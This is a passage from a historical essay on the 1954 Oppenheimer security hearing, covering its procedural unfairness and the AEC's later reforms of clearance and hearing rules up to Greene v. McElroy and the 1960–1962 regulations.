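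Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the transcript, argues that the Eisenhower administration mainly feared an attack from Senator Joseph McCarthy if it did nothing about the letter. On 3 December the President ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Under the AEC's 1950 rules, a manager consulted AEC staff and the contractor before deciding whether to suspend someone's access. In Oppenheimer's case, the President decided first, and the commissioners voted a week later to begin the regular procedure.

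Oppenheimer learned of this on 21 December from Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and Kenneth Nichols, its General Manager. They showed him a draft of the charges and gave him about a day to choose between giving up his contract and contesting the suspension. He refused to resign, and Nichols sent him the formal charges on 23 December.

The first 23 items dealt mostly with communist associations before and during the war. The twenty-fourth alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. None of the eighteen criteria of 1950 covered giving unwelcome advice. Zuckert (1954), one of the commissioners, defended the item in his own statement in the *Decision and Opinions*, saying that people had accused Oppenheimer of improper motives. If Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb to help the Soviet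 Union, his advice would certainly have mattered. But Nichols's item listed his moral, technical and political arguments and alleged no such motive.

The AEC gave Oppenheimer three extensions, and he answered on 4 March, 71 days after the charges instead of the usual ten.

Meanwhile the two sides looked for a way to avoid a hearing. According to Losin, Strauss told Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, that he would try to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored if Oppenheimer resigned. Garrison suggested restoring the clearance and not consulting Oppenheimer until it expired. Neither side accepted the other's plan. Strauss's offer would have briefly restored Oppenheimer's access, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that he was dangerous.

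The physicist I. I. Rabi made Garrison's point more bluntly at the hearing, saying that if the AEC did not want to consult Oppenheimer, it did not have to. Zuckert replied that letting the contract lapse would not have settled the matter, because Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer detailed weapons reports and other agencies relied on his AEC clearance when they asked for his advice. A government science committee had just told the AEC that the committee would need him for a study of national security. This was a good reason to decide about the clearance, but it also showed that people in government still wanted his help.

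### The board and its lawyer

Nichols formally appointed the board. Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina and a former Secretary of the Army, was its chairman. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman, and Ward Evans, a retired chemistry professor. Oppenheimer received their names on 15 March and replied two days later that he had no reason to challenge any of them. Losin reports that Strauss had selected the members himself, largely because he thought they would recommend refusing him clearance. Oppenheimer did not know this. The AEC barred anyone who had prejudged a case from sitting on a board, but this did not prevent an official from choosing people whose views he thought he could predict.

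From 5 to 9 April the board read the investigative files, as the rules required of every AEC board. But the members spent the week with Roger Robb, an outside trial lawyer the AEC had hired to present the case against Oppenheimer. Garrison asked to see the files, or at least to meet the board and respond in general terms to what it had read. The AEC refused both requests.

Polenberg assumes that Robb used the week to present the files in a way that made Oppenheimer look bad. That is likely, but the arrangement was unfair even if Robb said very little. Before Oppenheimer testified, the members had spent a week with Robb, his opponent, and had formed their first impressions from about 3,000 pages that Oppenheimer had no chance to answer.

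Under the 1950 rules, anyone assigned to help a board had to stay out of its deliberations. Evans's dissent was the board's only opinion in favour of clearance. Polenberg recounts that Gray found the draft so badly written that, after the hearing, he asked Robb, who had argued for refusal, to help rewrite it. Robb's editing of the dissent is very hard to reconcile with the rule. He also helped draft Nichols's recommendation to the commissioners.

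### Why Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance

On 18 January the AEC offered to speed up a clearance for Garrison. He wanted clearances for two colleagues as well, and when the AEC resisted he withdrew his own request. On 26 March he changed his mind and applied. He never received a clearance, and four times during the hearing the chairman sent Oppenheimer's lawyers out of the room.

Commissioner Campbell (1954) pointed out in the *Decision and Opinions* that Garrison had waited more than 60 days to submit his clearance papers, so Garrison was partly to blame for the delay. A year earlier, FBI investigations had taken about 45 days on average. One of that length would have finished around 10 May, four days after the hearing ended. But according to Losin, Robb got his clearance in eight days because Strauss intervened. At that speed, Garrison would have had his by 3 April, before the board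 opened the files.

A clearance would have helped Garrison with secret AEC documents, though it would not have let him read the FBI's reports. Weeks before the hearing, he had asked for the minutes of the 1947 clearance and other papers, and Nichols had refused. Officials then declassified some of the material he had been denied, shortly before Robb used it to cross-examine witnesses or even on the spot. Nichols replied that he had offered to supply relevant documents if disclosure was consistent with the national interest. Garrison answered convincingly that if the AEC could declassify a paper in time to surprise a witness with it, it could have given him the paper in advance.

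### The wiretaps

The FBI began watching Oppenheimer on 1 January 1954 at Strauss's urging. Agents followed him, tapped his telephone and reported on his search for lawyers, choice of witnesses and plans for the defence. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* states that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, approved taps on Oppenheimer's home and office. Losin dates the eavesdropping earlier, to 21 December 1953, when Oppenheimer consulted two lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged.

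The reports went to Strauss, who passed information to Robb. The historian Priscilla McMillan, whom Losin quotes, counted at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI official carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954.

The FBI agent in charge of the surveillance, in Newark, warned his superiors that the tap might reveal discussions between a lawyer and client. They replied that Oppenheimer was not facing criminal charges and might flee the country. On 7 April the agent reported that the tap had produced "absolutely no information of security interest" and that he saw no logical reason to continue it. Strauss asked the FBI to keep it for about two more weeks, until the hearing was over. A few days later he told the FBI that the tap had been "most helpful".

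The agent's report undermines the security argument for the tap, which otherwise served only to help the AEC win. Strauss would later vote on the result. A week into the hearing, before most of Oppenheimer's witnesses had appeared, he told an FBI agent that on the evidence so far the board had to recommend refusing clearance.

### Robb's questions about Haakon Chevalier

Gray opened the hearing by calling it an inquiry and not a trial, as AEC boards were supposed to do. Robb treated it as a trial and refused to tell Garrison in advance which witnesses he would call. The New York Sun's *Move To Restore Reputation Of 'Father of A-Bomb'* quotes Martin Sherwin, a biographer of Oppenheimer, as saying that Robb met the physicist Edward Teller the night before Teller testified and told him things Robb knew would upset him.

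Robb's most damaging questions concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend of Oppenheimer's who taught French at Berkeley. In early 1943 Chevalier told Oppenheimer that George Eltenton, a British engineer, had a way to pass atomic research to the Russians. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but reported nothing for months. In August he told Boris Pash, an army security officer, that Eltenton had used intermediaries to approach three people on the project. Oppenheimer refused to name Chevalier until December, when General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that there had been only one approach, and at the hearing he admitted that he had lied about there being three.

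The AEC's majority used this admission to argue that Oppenheimer had committed a crime by lying to a federal officer if his 1943 story was false, or had committed perjury before the board if it was true. Nichols thought the story was probably true, because an innocent man would hardly invent one that made both himself and his friend look guilty.

Smyth (1954), the only commissioner to vote for clearance, pointed out in his dissent in the *Decision and Opinions* that Oppenheimer had given the same account since 1946, and that he told the board the older story was false before Robb produced the recording of it. Polenberg suggests another possible motive for the lie, that Oppenheimer was protecting his brother Frank, whose part in the affair remains unclear. This would answer Nichols's question about why Oppenheimer made up such a harmful story, but it would also mean that he was still concealing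 something in 1954.

### The board's recommendation

The board reported on 27 May. Gray and Morgan concluded that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen with an unusual ability to keep secrets, but they recommended refusal for four reasons:

1. His continuing conduct and associations showed serious disregard for the security system.
2. He was open to influence by other people.
3. His conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future work.
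4. He had been less than candid with the board in several instances.

The third reason depended largely on Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The board found that after Truman's decision he had not openly opposed the bomb, refused to cooperate, or urged others not to work on it. Gray and Morgan still thought that the programme would have started sooner if he had supported it enthusiastically. They insisted that "no man should be tried for the expression of his opinions", but they held it against him that he had not told other scientists he had dropped his opposition. Garrison asked how any scientist could safely advise the government if a later board might judge his enthusiasm.

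The choice of legal test also mattered, because it allowed the board to recommend refusing clearance without stating outright that Oppenheimer was a danger. The test in the 1946 Act was whether clearance would endanger the common defence and security. Gray and Morgan wrote that restoring his clearance would not do so if loyalty were the only consideration. They recommended refusal because they could not find that clearance would be "clearly consistent" with the country's security interests, a test taken from Eisenhower's order of 1953. The AEC had cited both the Act and the order in the charges.

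Evans agreed with the findings of fact and conceded that, taken alone, they would require refusing clearance. But the AEC had known most of these facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. Evans thought Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947 because he had since acquired better judgment and had fewer communist friends. He thought refusing clearance would leave "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country" and might discourage the scientists the programme depended on.

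Evans's argument was strongest on the old associations, because the AEC had judged them an acceptable risk in 1947 and they were now seven years further in the past. His argument was weaker on Chevalier, whom Oppenheimer had visited in Paris in December 1953, and on Oppenheimer's testimony at the hearing. Evans thought the testimony showed that Oppenheimer was naive but extremely honest.

Polenberg describes private correspondence in which Gray wrote that he should have used a double negative and said the board could not conclude that Oppenheimer was *not* loyal. The public finding of loyalty therefore overstated the majority's confidence in him.

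### How the commissioners took over

Under the published rules, the General Manager made the final decision. On 18 May, while the board was deliberating, the commissioners voted three to two to decide the case themselves. Campbell voted against this because he thought it wrong to change the rules in the middle of a case. He then proposed amending the published procedure to match the new practice, but the commissioners rejected that too, three to two.

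On 28 May Nichols sent Oppenheimer the board's report and offered him a hearing before the Review Board. The letter (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) gave him until at least 7 June to ask for a review and 20 days to submit a written argument, which met the usual time limits. Garrison declined the review on 1 June and asked to argue the case directly before the commissioners, because he feared that his client's contract would expire before a review was finished. If Oppenheimer had used all 20 days, the Review Board, Nichols and the commissioners would have had less than two weeks to finish before the contract expired.

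The AEC did not deny Oppenheimer the Review Board, but the commissioners refused to hear Garrison in person and gave him only until 7 June to submit a written brief. As a result, no one neutral questioned the local board's reasoning with Oppenheimer's lawyers present.

Nichols sent the commissioners his own recommendation on 12 June. In an ordinary case, the accused could read an unfavourable recommendation from the regional manager and reply to it before the General Manager decided. Oppenheimer could not reply to Nichols's recommendation because he did not see it until the AEC published it after the decision. The rules did forbid officials to show the accused information about his value to the programme. That could have justified withholding Nichols's view that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable", but not his arguments about Chevalier.

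### The publication of the transcript

Gray had promised more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in publishing the proceedings. On 15 June, two weeks before the decision, the AEC released the transcript, which ran to 992 printed pages with the secret passages removed. Some witnesses had testified believing that their words would stay private, and the AEC did not ask their permission to publish them.

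Strauss later said that the AEC published the hearing transcript because Zuckert had lost part of it on a train on 11 June. But Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who had drafted the charges, wrote in 1977 that the commissioners had discussed publication on 7 June, and authorised it only after somebody had found the missing papers. According to Green, a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that the transcript would damage his image, and Strauss hoped that publishing it would win over wavering commissioners. The dates are strong evidence against Strauss's explanation. Green's account of the motive is less certain, because he had asked to leave the case in February.

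Oppenheimer's side had published documents too. Garrison expected McCarthy to reveal the case, so he gave the charges and Oppenheimer's answer to the *New York Times* at the start of the hearing. He also released the board's report on 1 June. This gave the AEC an excuse to reply in public, but the AEC was still bound by its promise to the witnesses.

### How the reasons changed

The AEC relied on different reasons at each stage:

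| Document | Communist associations | Hydrogen bomb | Honesty and conduct | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 23 December | The main subject of the first 23 items | He had opposed the bomb and slowed its development | The allegations raised questions about his truthfulness | In question |
| Board majority, 27 May | They showed disregard for security | His lack of enthusiasm was disturbing | He was open to influence and less than candid | Loyal |
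| General Manager, 12 June | He had been a communist in all but party membership | Relevant only to whether he told the truth | He had lied about Chevalier and other matters | No direct evidence of disloyalty |
| Commission majority, 29 June | They went beyond "tolerable limits of prudence" | Set aside | He had "fundamental defects" of character | No finding of disloyalty |

After scientists protested that the board was punishing Oppenheimer for his advice, the hydrogen bomb was no longer given as a reason for denying him clearance. Polenberg believes that Nichols and Robb still blamed him for the delay but did not want to alienate scientists. The AEC's majority went further and wrote that the board had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. This was a generous reading, since the board's report listed his conduct over the bomb among its four reasons.

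The change also put Oppenheimer's lawyers at a disadvantage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1954), the second half of their brief of 7 June dealt with the board's four reasons. Five days later Nichols dropped one of them and put much more weight on whether Oppenheimer had told the truth. The charges had mentioned his veracity and the board had criticised his candour, so Polenberg is not quite right that this issue was absent from the charges and from the board's discussion. But Nichols was the first to conclude formally that Oppenheimer's testimony about Chevalier was false.

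### The commissioners' opinions

The majority supported its finding about character with six examples. Smyth answered each of them:

| Example | What the majority found | Smyth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier, 1943 | Oppenheimer lied to Pash in 1943 or to the board in 1954 | Inexcusable, but eleven years old and never repeated |
| Rossi Lomanitz, a former student | He denied knowing in 1943 that Lomanitz was a communist, but army records showed that he knew | An understandable error of memory; the letter he wrote for Lomanitz in 1943 was proper |
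| Rudy Lambert, a party official | He indicated in 1943 that he did not know Lambert, but had met him at least six times | The charge relied on a garbled transcript |
| Bernard Peters, a physicist | He contradicted his own secret testimony to Congress in a letter to a newspaper | He was defending Peters's right to teach, and sent Congress a copy |
| Glenn Seaborg, a committee member | He said he had not known Seaborg's view of the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but had a letter from him | He had nothing to gain by hiding the letter, which he handed over in his own files |
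| Joseph Weinberg, a physicist | In 1950 he denied having known early on that Weinberg was a communist, but had told the army so in 1943 | The charge relied on a garbled transcript |

Smyth was right that most of these examples were weak. Several compared what Oppenheimer remembered in 1950 or 1954 with a record made in 1943. The story he told Pash was different, because Oppenheimer admitted making it up.

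The deeper disagreement was over what made someone a security risk. Smyth thought character and associations mattered only if they made a person more likely to reveal secrets. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer for much of eleven years and found no sign that he had ever revealed any. Smyth wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship" and that someone who protected secrets had shown enough regard for it.

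The majority thought that a person with so much access had to meet "exemplary standards", and that lying to security officers failed to meet them. This argument has some force, since officers cannot protect a laboratory if its director misleads them about a spy, and Oppenheimer had delayed their search for the intermediary by four months. But the argument justified a severe judgment of his conduct in 1943 more clearly than a prediction about his conduct in 1954.

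Three of the four commissioners who voted to refuse clearance also gave their own reasons. Zuckert relied on the combination of incidents and found no single one decisive. Campbell thought the commissioners should act like an appeals court and uphold the General Manager unless there was new evidence, a breach of procedure or some other substantial reason. Murray (1954) rejected the hydrogen bomb charge completely, writing that "lack of enthusiasm is not a justiciable matter". But he defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules, and by that definition alone he found Oppenheimer disloyal. This definition could misjudge both a careless patriot and a spy who followed every rule until he was caught.

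### Whether he had a "just hearing"

The majority wrote of Oppenheimer, "In our opinion he had a just hearing." He had four lawyers, saw every witness who testified, and could cross-examine them all. Campbell added that nobody had challenged the board's integrity and that the defence brief did not complain of unfair treatment. Garrison had thanked the board for its fairness, but in his letter of 1 June he also complained about the secret files and the documents Robb had produced by surprise. He could not complain about the wiretap reports because he did not know about them.

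Opinion was divided at the time. TIME's *National Affairs* found ample evidence in the transcript to explain the board's vote. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in *Varied Press Reaction To Oppenheimer Case*, approved that Oppenheimer had been treated the same as lesser scientists. According to *Protest by U.S. Scientists*, the Federation of American Scientists called the board's findings "unfair" and thought the security system now gave more weight to political risks than to leaks.

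Sherwin, in his foreword to McMillan (2018), *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, accuses Strauss and Robb of a series of illegal violations of due process, all contrary to the AEC's hearing rules. The evidence of serious unfairness is overwhelming, but the rules themselves allowed some of it. Any worker with a doubtful file faced a board that had read FBI reports he could not see, and his lawyer might have to leave when secret information was discussed. Oppenheimer's case was different because Strauss, a commissioner who would judge him, was secretly helping the opposing side, and Robb, that side's lawyer, contributed to the opinions that followed.

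A fair hearing might have ended differently. Oppenheimer would still have had to admit that he had lied to Pash and had recently visited Chevalier. But if one more board member had voted for him, the board would have recommended clearance, and the commissioners would then have had to explain why they were overruling it.

### The order of December 2022

On 16 December 2022 Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she called the process flawed and contrary to the AEC's own regulations. She concluded in her order, which Losin quotes, that these failures "were material to the fairness of the proceeding". She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

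Granholm also wrote that the AEC's leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*. She cited an AEC lawyer who had reviewed the case years later and concluded that "the system failed". The newspaper reports that her order also said the AEC had not questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty. This is true of the majority's opinion, but Nichols had questioned his loyalty in the charges, and Murray had denied outright that he was loyal.

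The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* replied that the AEC had been right to revoke the clearance, and that reversing a defunct agency's decision did nothing for a man who had died 55 years before. Much of the article attacks Granholm, but its claim that the AEC was right should be taken seriously. The best evidence for it is Oppenheimer's admission that he lied to a security officer about an attempt at espionage. Granholm's order does not contradict that evidence. An unfair hearing can reach a correct result, and she cancelled the refusal without deciding whether a fair board would have cleared him.

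## What did the AEC change between 1954 and 1962?

In 1954 a person could lose a Q clearance because of a statement by someone whose name he never learned, but from 1962 he had a right to cross-examine most of the people who had made damaging statements about him. A new Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1954, the hearing procedure was revised in May 1956, and separate rules for contractors' workers followed in 1960. The biggest change followed a 1959 Supreme Court decision about an engineer whose work did not involve atomic energy.

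### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 became law on 30 August, two months after the AEC's decision on Oppenheimer. Congress wrote it mainly to let private companies develop atomic power and to allow more exchange of information with allies. Section 145 kept the old test for access to Restricted Data, under which the AEC had to determine that clearing a person would not endanger the common defence and security. It also kept the division of work between the Civil Service Commission and the FBI, but gave the AEC more freedom to decide how closely to investigate people.

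Until then, anyone who needed any Restricted Data had to be fully investigated, whether the data concerned bomb design or a minor detail of reactor engineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954) noted that the AEC's own staff also needed a complete check, whatever their work. Section 145 directed the AEC to set written standards for investigations, based on where people worked, what they did and how important the data was.

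This change led to the L clearance, which gave contractors' staff access to Restricted Data classified no higher than Confidential, the lowest grade of secrecy. The AEC created it using the power Congress gave it in section 145 to vary the investigation. Young credits the Act itself with creating the L clearance, but section 145 names no grades of clearance. An L clearance required only a National Agency Check, a search of federal agencies' files. Every AEC employee, and anyone else who needed Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data, still needed a Q clearance and a full field investigation.

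The AEC could ask for a full investigation if the file check turned up derogatory information, but this safeguard worked only if some agency already had that information on file. Holmes & Narver had found in 1949 that a search of files could miss a lot, although it had searched only local files. The AEC was accepting a greater risk of misjudging people who could do less damage.

The saving depended on how much information the AEC classified as Confidential. In the first half of 1956, according to the Atomic Energy Commission (1956), a working group reviewed more than 30,000 technical reports and found that nearly 11,000 needed no classification and more than 8,000 could go down a grade. Once a report dropped from Secret to Confidential, an engineer could read it with an L clearance instead of a Q. The AEC's operating contractors employed about 89,000 people in May 1956. If one in ten had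 needed only an L clearance instead of a Q, the AEC would have avoided about 8,900 full investigations, which would have cost some $1.8 million at 1953 prices.

The Act also meant that more people needed clearance. Under a new programme, a company could apply for an access permit if it might use Restricted Data in its business. The permit did not cover weapons data or Top Secret information, and the company's staff still needed L or Q clearances. By mid-1956 the AEC had issued 912 permits.

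Foreign citizens could not take the quicker route, because they needed a full investigation even for an L clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Processing of Aliens for AEC Clearance Under the Access Permit Program* (1956) includes a letter from General Dynamics, which wanted the physicist Freeman Dyson to work on reactors. AEC officials proposed letting a permit holder request clearance for a foreign citizen if the work was important to peaceful atomic energy, the job was essential, the person had unique skills, and the permit holder could not find a comparable American. The investigation would usually involve enquiries abroad, which officials warned could be slow and inconclusive.

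Congress also settled a legal doubt about emergency clearances for contractors' staff. The 1946 Act had not provided for them, and Senator Hickenlooper had attacked the practice in 1949. The 1954 Act explicitly allowed the commissioners or the General Manager to give anyone access before an investigation if they determined that this was "clearly consistent with the national interest".

### The scientists' proposals of July 1954

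The Act did not deal with hearings, the part of the Oppenheimer case that had angered scientists. On 5 July 1954 the Federation's executive committee asked President Eisenhower to appoint a board of citizens, including scientists, to reassess the security programme. The committee argued that a system aimed at complete safety would reject talented people unnecessarily and so weaken the country.

The Federation's Los Alamos branch was more specific. Its members studied the Oppenheimer transcript and opinions, and on 16 July they gave Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, a programme of six points. The AEC adopted some of it in the regulation it issued in May 1956:

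| Los Alamos proposal | The AEC's regulation of 1956 |
|---|---|
| Balance a person's possible contribution against the need for secrecy | Partly adopted: the General Manager had to consider both, but boards could not consider the contribution |
| Clear people unless there is reasonable doubt that they meet the requirements | Not adopted: a board still had to recommend refusal unless it found that clearance would be safe |
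| Limit and describe the reasons for calling someone a risk | Partly adopted: the criteria were clearer, but the AEC could still go beyond them |
| Do not let associations outweigh convincing evidence of loyalty and discretion | Partly adopted: the AEC rewrote the criteria on associations |
| Let people bring technical and moral arguments, labelled as such, to any discussion | Not adopted |
| Protect the right to dissent | Not adopted |

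The last two proposals responded to the charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners had set that charge aside in their decision but did not write a rule to prevent similar charges, so an adviser who disagreed with a weapons programme in 1957 had to rely on the AEC not to bring one.

Lloyd Berkner, who headed the group of universities that ran Brookhaven, wrote in July 1954 that a scientist's clearance was never permanent, so the scientist was in constant danger of having to defend the same past again. Each review could cover the scientist's whole life, and an indiscretion that had seemed harmless at the time might later count as a risk. Berkner feared that scientists would protect their reputations by avoiding any idea with a military use.

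### How the AEC came to revise its procedure

Scientists were still protesting at the end of 1954. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Program Under Attack* (1955) describes "alarm and resentment" over security procedures at the American Association for the Advancement of Science's meeting in Berkeley. In January 1955 the directors of eight AEC laboratories asked for a committee to help revise the standards and procedures.

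The committee included the heads of Los Alamos, Argonne, Oak Ridge and the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, as well as the AEC's chief lawyer, William Mitchell, and its director of security, John Waters. The laboratory heads had a practical interest in the result, since they lost staff when the AEC refused a clearance, and they had to recruit scientists who had read about Oppenheimer.

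The AEC published the new regulation on 10 May 1956, and it took effect the same day. It combined the criteria and the hearing procedure, and covered AEC staff, contractors' staff, licensees and holders of access permits. The AEC said it had drawn on eight years of experience and on the scientists' recommendations. It also codified the informal interviews it had used since 1947.

### The government's lawyer

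Under the 1950 procedure, a manager could assign someone to help a board bring out the facts. In 1956 the AEC required the manager to appoint a lawyer for every board. This lawyer, the "Counsel to the Board", had to question witnesses and bring out both favourable and unfavourable facts, without acting like a prosecutor. He also had to explain the procedure to any accused person who came without a lawyer.

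The AEC now required the board's lawyer to look for evidence on both sides, a very different job from the one Roger Robb had done in 1954. Robb argued against Oppenheimer throughout the hearing, although the AEC's transcript for 30 April lists him and a colleague, C. A. Rolander, as "Counsel for the Board".

The lawyer could not take part in the board's deliberations or give it an opinion on the case. These limits already existed in 1950, and Robb had helped edit Ward Evans's dissent despite them. The AEC then also barred the lawyer from the regional manager's discussions about what to recommend to the General Manager.

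Even this longer list of limits would not have stopped everything Robb did. He helped Kenneth Nichols, the General Manager, draft a recommendation to the commissioners, but the new ban mentioned only the regional manager and his staff. The AEC also did not forbid the government's lawyer to sit with a board while it read the secret files before a hearing, so a board could still spend a week with him before it met the accused.

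### Board members, deadlines and suspension

The AEC also tried to make the boards more independent. In 1950 it had asked only that one member know the person's field of work, where practicable. Now it also wanted one member to be a lawyer. AEC employees could no longer judge AEC staff or applicants for AEC jobs, and a contractor's employees could no longer judge their colleagues or applicants to their firm.

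The accused kept the right to challenge a board member for cause within 72 hours. The AEC now made clear that this right covered replacement members too, but the manager who had chosen the board still decided whether a challenge was justified.

The AEC gave people 20 days instead of ten to answer the charges against them, and a week's notice of the hearing instead of 48 hours. Its security division and lawyers also had to approve the charges before the manager signed them, so officials in Washington could remove any that were vague or trivial.

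The power to suspend a clearance also moved to Washington. In 1950 the regional manager decided whether an employee kept access while a case continued. From 1956 only the General Manager could order a suspension, after considering how serious the information against the employee was and how much harm the person could do in the job. An employee could still lose access, and sometimes pay, long before a hearing board met.

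### Witnesses in 1956

Witnesses, who had been able to choose to testify unsworn, now all had to swear or affirm and answer questions in cross-examination. The rule did not cover people who gave statements without attending the hearing, and their statements were often the most damaging.

As before, a board could ask the manager to produce a witness, and the manager had to make every effort to do so. If the witness did not appear, the board now had to consider that fact and any reasons for it. When a source had to remain secret, the board could ask the source to testify privately. The board and its lawyer could question the source thoroughly, but the accused was not present and received no transcript.

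*The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program* discussed having a special board question unnamed informants. The AEC instead gave the job to the board hearing the case, which was probably an improvement because its members would know what the accused had said and could ask the informant about it.

In the invented case of Robert Hale, an informant confused him with Daniel Price, the treasurer of a political club. Under the 1956 rules, the board could have asked the informant in private to describe the treasurer, and might have discovered the mistake. But the board could not make the FBI produce the informant, and if the FBI refused, the informant's statement stayed in the file.

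The AEC told boards to take into account any disadvantage that secrecy caused the accused. According to Young, the Defense Department had already told its boards in February 1955 to consider whether a person had been unable to question informants. Such instructions are hard to apply because a board member who believes an anonymous statement may give it a little less weight, but cannot know whether cross-examination would have weakened it slightly or discredited it entirely.

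The accused still could not read the investigative reports, and the board still had to consider them.

### Findings, value and repeated reviews

Boards already had to decide whether each charge was true or false and to give reasons. The 1956 regulation also required the manager to make a specific finding on every charge. If he recommended refusal, the accused received a copy of his findings and could answer them before the Review Board. The AEC did not require the General Manager to explain the final decision in the same way.

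The AEC separated the assessment of danger from that of a person's usefulness, which the 1950 criteria had told officials to balance. Neither the local board nor the Review Board could now consider what the programme would lose without the person. If the manager recommended refusal, he reported on this loss, and the General Manager took it into account in the final decision. Boards therefore had to apply the same test to a typist as to a famous physicist, although the General Manager could still treat the physicist more generously.

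The regulation partly addressed Berkner's complaint. Once the General Manager had cleared someone after a hearing, the AEC could reopen the case only if it received new and substantially derogatory information, or if the person was to see significantly more, or more sensitive, data. People a manager had cleared without a hearing had less protection, because the director of security could approve a new review of their cases for any reason.

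The commissioners cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 without a hearing, so the stronger rule would not have covered him. Even if it had, the AEC could have cited his December 1953 visit to Haakon Chevalier as new information. The rule gave more help to a chemist whose only problem was a communist brother the AEC already knew about.

A person who had lost a case could ask for another review only if he had a genuine job offer that required access to Restricted Data. He also needed either important new evidence that he had left out earlier through no fault of his own, or convincing evidence of reform.

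### The proposals of 1956 and 1957

In 1956 a committee of the New York City Bar published a large study of federal security programmes and urged the government to limit security screening to sensitive jobs. The AEC already did this for contractors' workers, who needed clearance only for access to Restricted Data, but all of its own staff still needed Q clearances.

The committee also criticized some managers, who were supposed to appoint a new board for each case, for choosing "the same persons over and over again" (quoted in Young). Experienced members probably ran better hearings, but they might also come to see themselves as part of the manager's office, especially if they wanted to be reappointed. The AEC did not limit reappointments in 1956, and Young repeated the criticism when he described the rules in force at the end of 1964.

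In 1957 the Commission on Government Security, which Congress had set up, proposed a central security office with hearing examiners independent of the agency that brought the charges. The AEC kept its own hearing boards. The commission also proposed abolishing the Confidential classification, but the government kept it, and the AEC's L clearance continued to depend on it.

Neither study gave the accused a right to question secret sources at the AEC. That came through the courts.

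### Greene v. McElroy

William Greene was vice president and general manager of the Engineering and Research Corporation, a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed forces. He joined in 1937 as a junior engineer and was earning $18,000 a year when he lost his job in 1953. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) credits him with designing a rocket launcher and speeding up the development of an electronic flight simulator, both of which the Navy used.

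The armed forces gave Greene three clearances in 1949 and 1950, two of them for Top Secret information. In December 1951 a joint security board revoked them. It alleged that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with communists, entertained Soviet military officers, visited the Soviet embassy and attended a dinner given by a communist front.

Greene appealed, and another board heard him in January 1952. He testified that the communists were friends of his former wife, and that his political differences with her were a main reason the marriage had failed. Company executives confirmed that he had visited embassies to sell the company's products, and several military officers who had worked with him testified that he was loyal and discreet. The government called no witnesses. The board's questions showed that it was relying on confidential reports, and its members had apparently never met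 the people quoted in them. The board still found in his favour and cleared him for Secret work.

In March 1953 the Secretary of Defense abolished both boards. Three weeks later the Secretary of the Navy, Robert Anderson, reviewed Greene's file and, without holding a hearing, told the company to keep him away from all secret Navy work. The company had no other work for Greene, its general manager, so it dismissed him. When the company asked to discuss the matter, the Navy replied that further discussion would "serve no useful purpose".

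A new board heard Greene's case in April 1954. Nineteen days before the hearing, he received a longer list of charges, which included having communist publications at home and investing about $1,000 in a radio station. One charge was that "many apparently reliable witnesses" had testified that he sympathized with his wife's politics. The Court found nothing in the record showing that any witness had testified about this at a hearing. At most, people had made statements to investigators. Greene lost again and could not find another job as an aeronautical engineer.

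On 29 June 1959 the Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour. In an opinion by Chief Justice Earl Warren, the Court held that an agency needed explicit authorisation from the President or Congress to take away a man's profession without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. The government argued that the Defense Department had such authority, citing presidential orders on secret information, laws on defence organisation and military purchasing, and Congress's repeated funding of the programme. The Court found none of these sufficient. It did not decide whether Greene was a risk.

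The Court therefore did not decide whether the government could constitutionally use secret informants against a worker if the President or Congress had clearly approved it, though it called this an area of "questionable constitutionality." The ruling left the government free to get that approval and try again, in which case a court might have to decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

The Greene decision concerned the Defense Department, but the AEC had much the same problem. The AEC had a stronger legal basis for clearances, because Congress had required them in the Atomic Energy Act. Congress had also given it the power to hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. But section 145 of the act did not mention confrontation, so it did not explicitly allow the AEC to conceal accusers' identities. A contractor's engineer who lost a Q clearance because of an anonymous statement could have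 used Greene's argument.

### Executive Order 10865 and the rules of 1960

On 20 February 1960, Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865, which covered secret information held by private industry. The order gave contractors' workers a right to cross-examine people who had made statements against them. It also listed the circumstances in which an agency could refuse cross-examination, giving agencies the explicit authority that the Court had found missing in Greene's case.

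To comply, the AEC issued its first separate regulation for industry later in 1960. The 1956 regulation remained in force, but only for the AEC's own employees, consultants and job applicants. For two years, industry workers had a stronger right to face their accusers than AEC employees did. This reversed the position under the 1946 Act, which had guaranteed a review only to AEC employees.

In May 1962 the AEC replaced both regulations with a single one and so extended the industrial workers' protection to its own staff.

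### The right of confrontation in 1962

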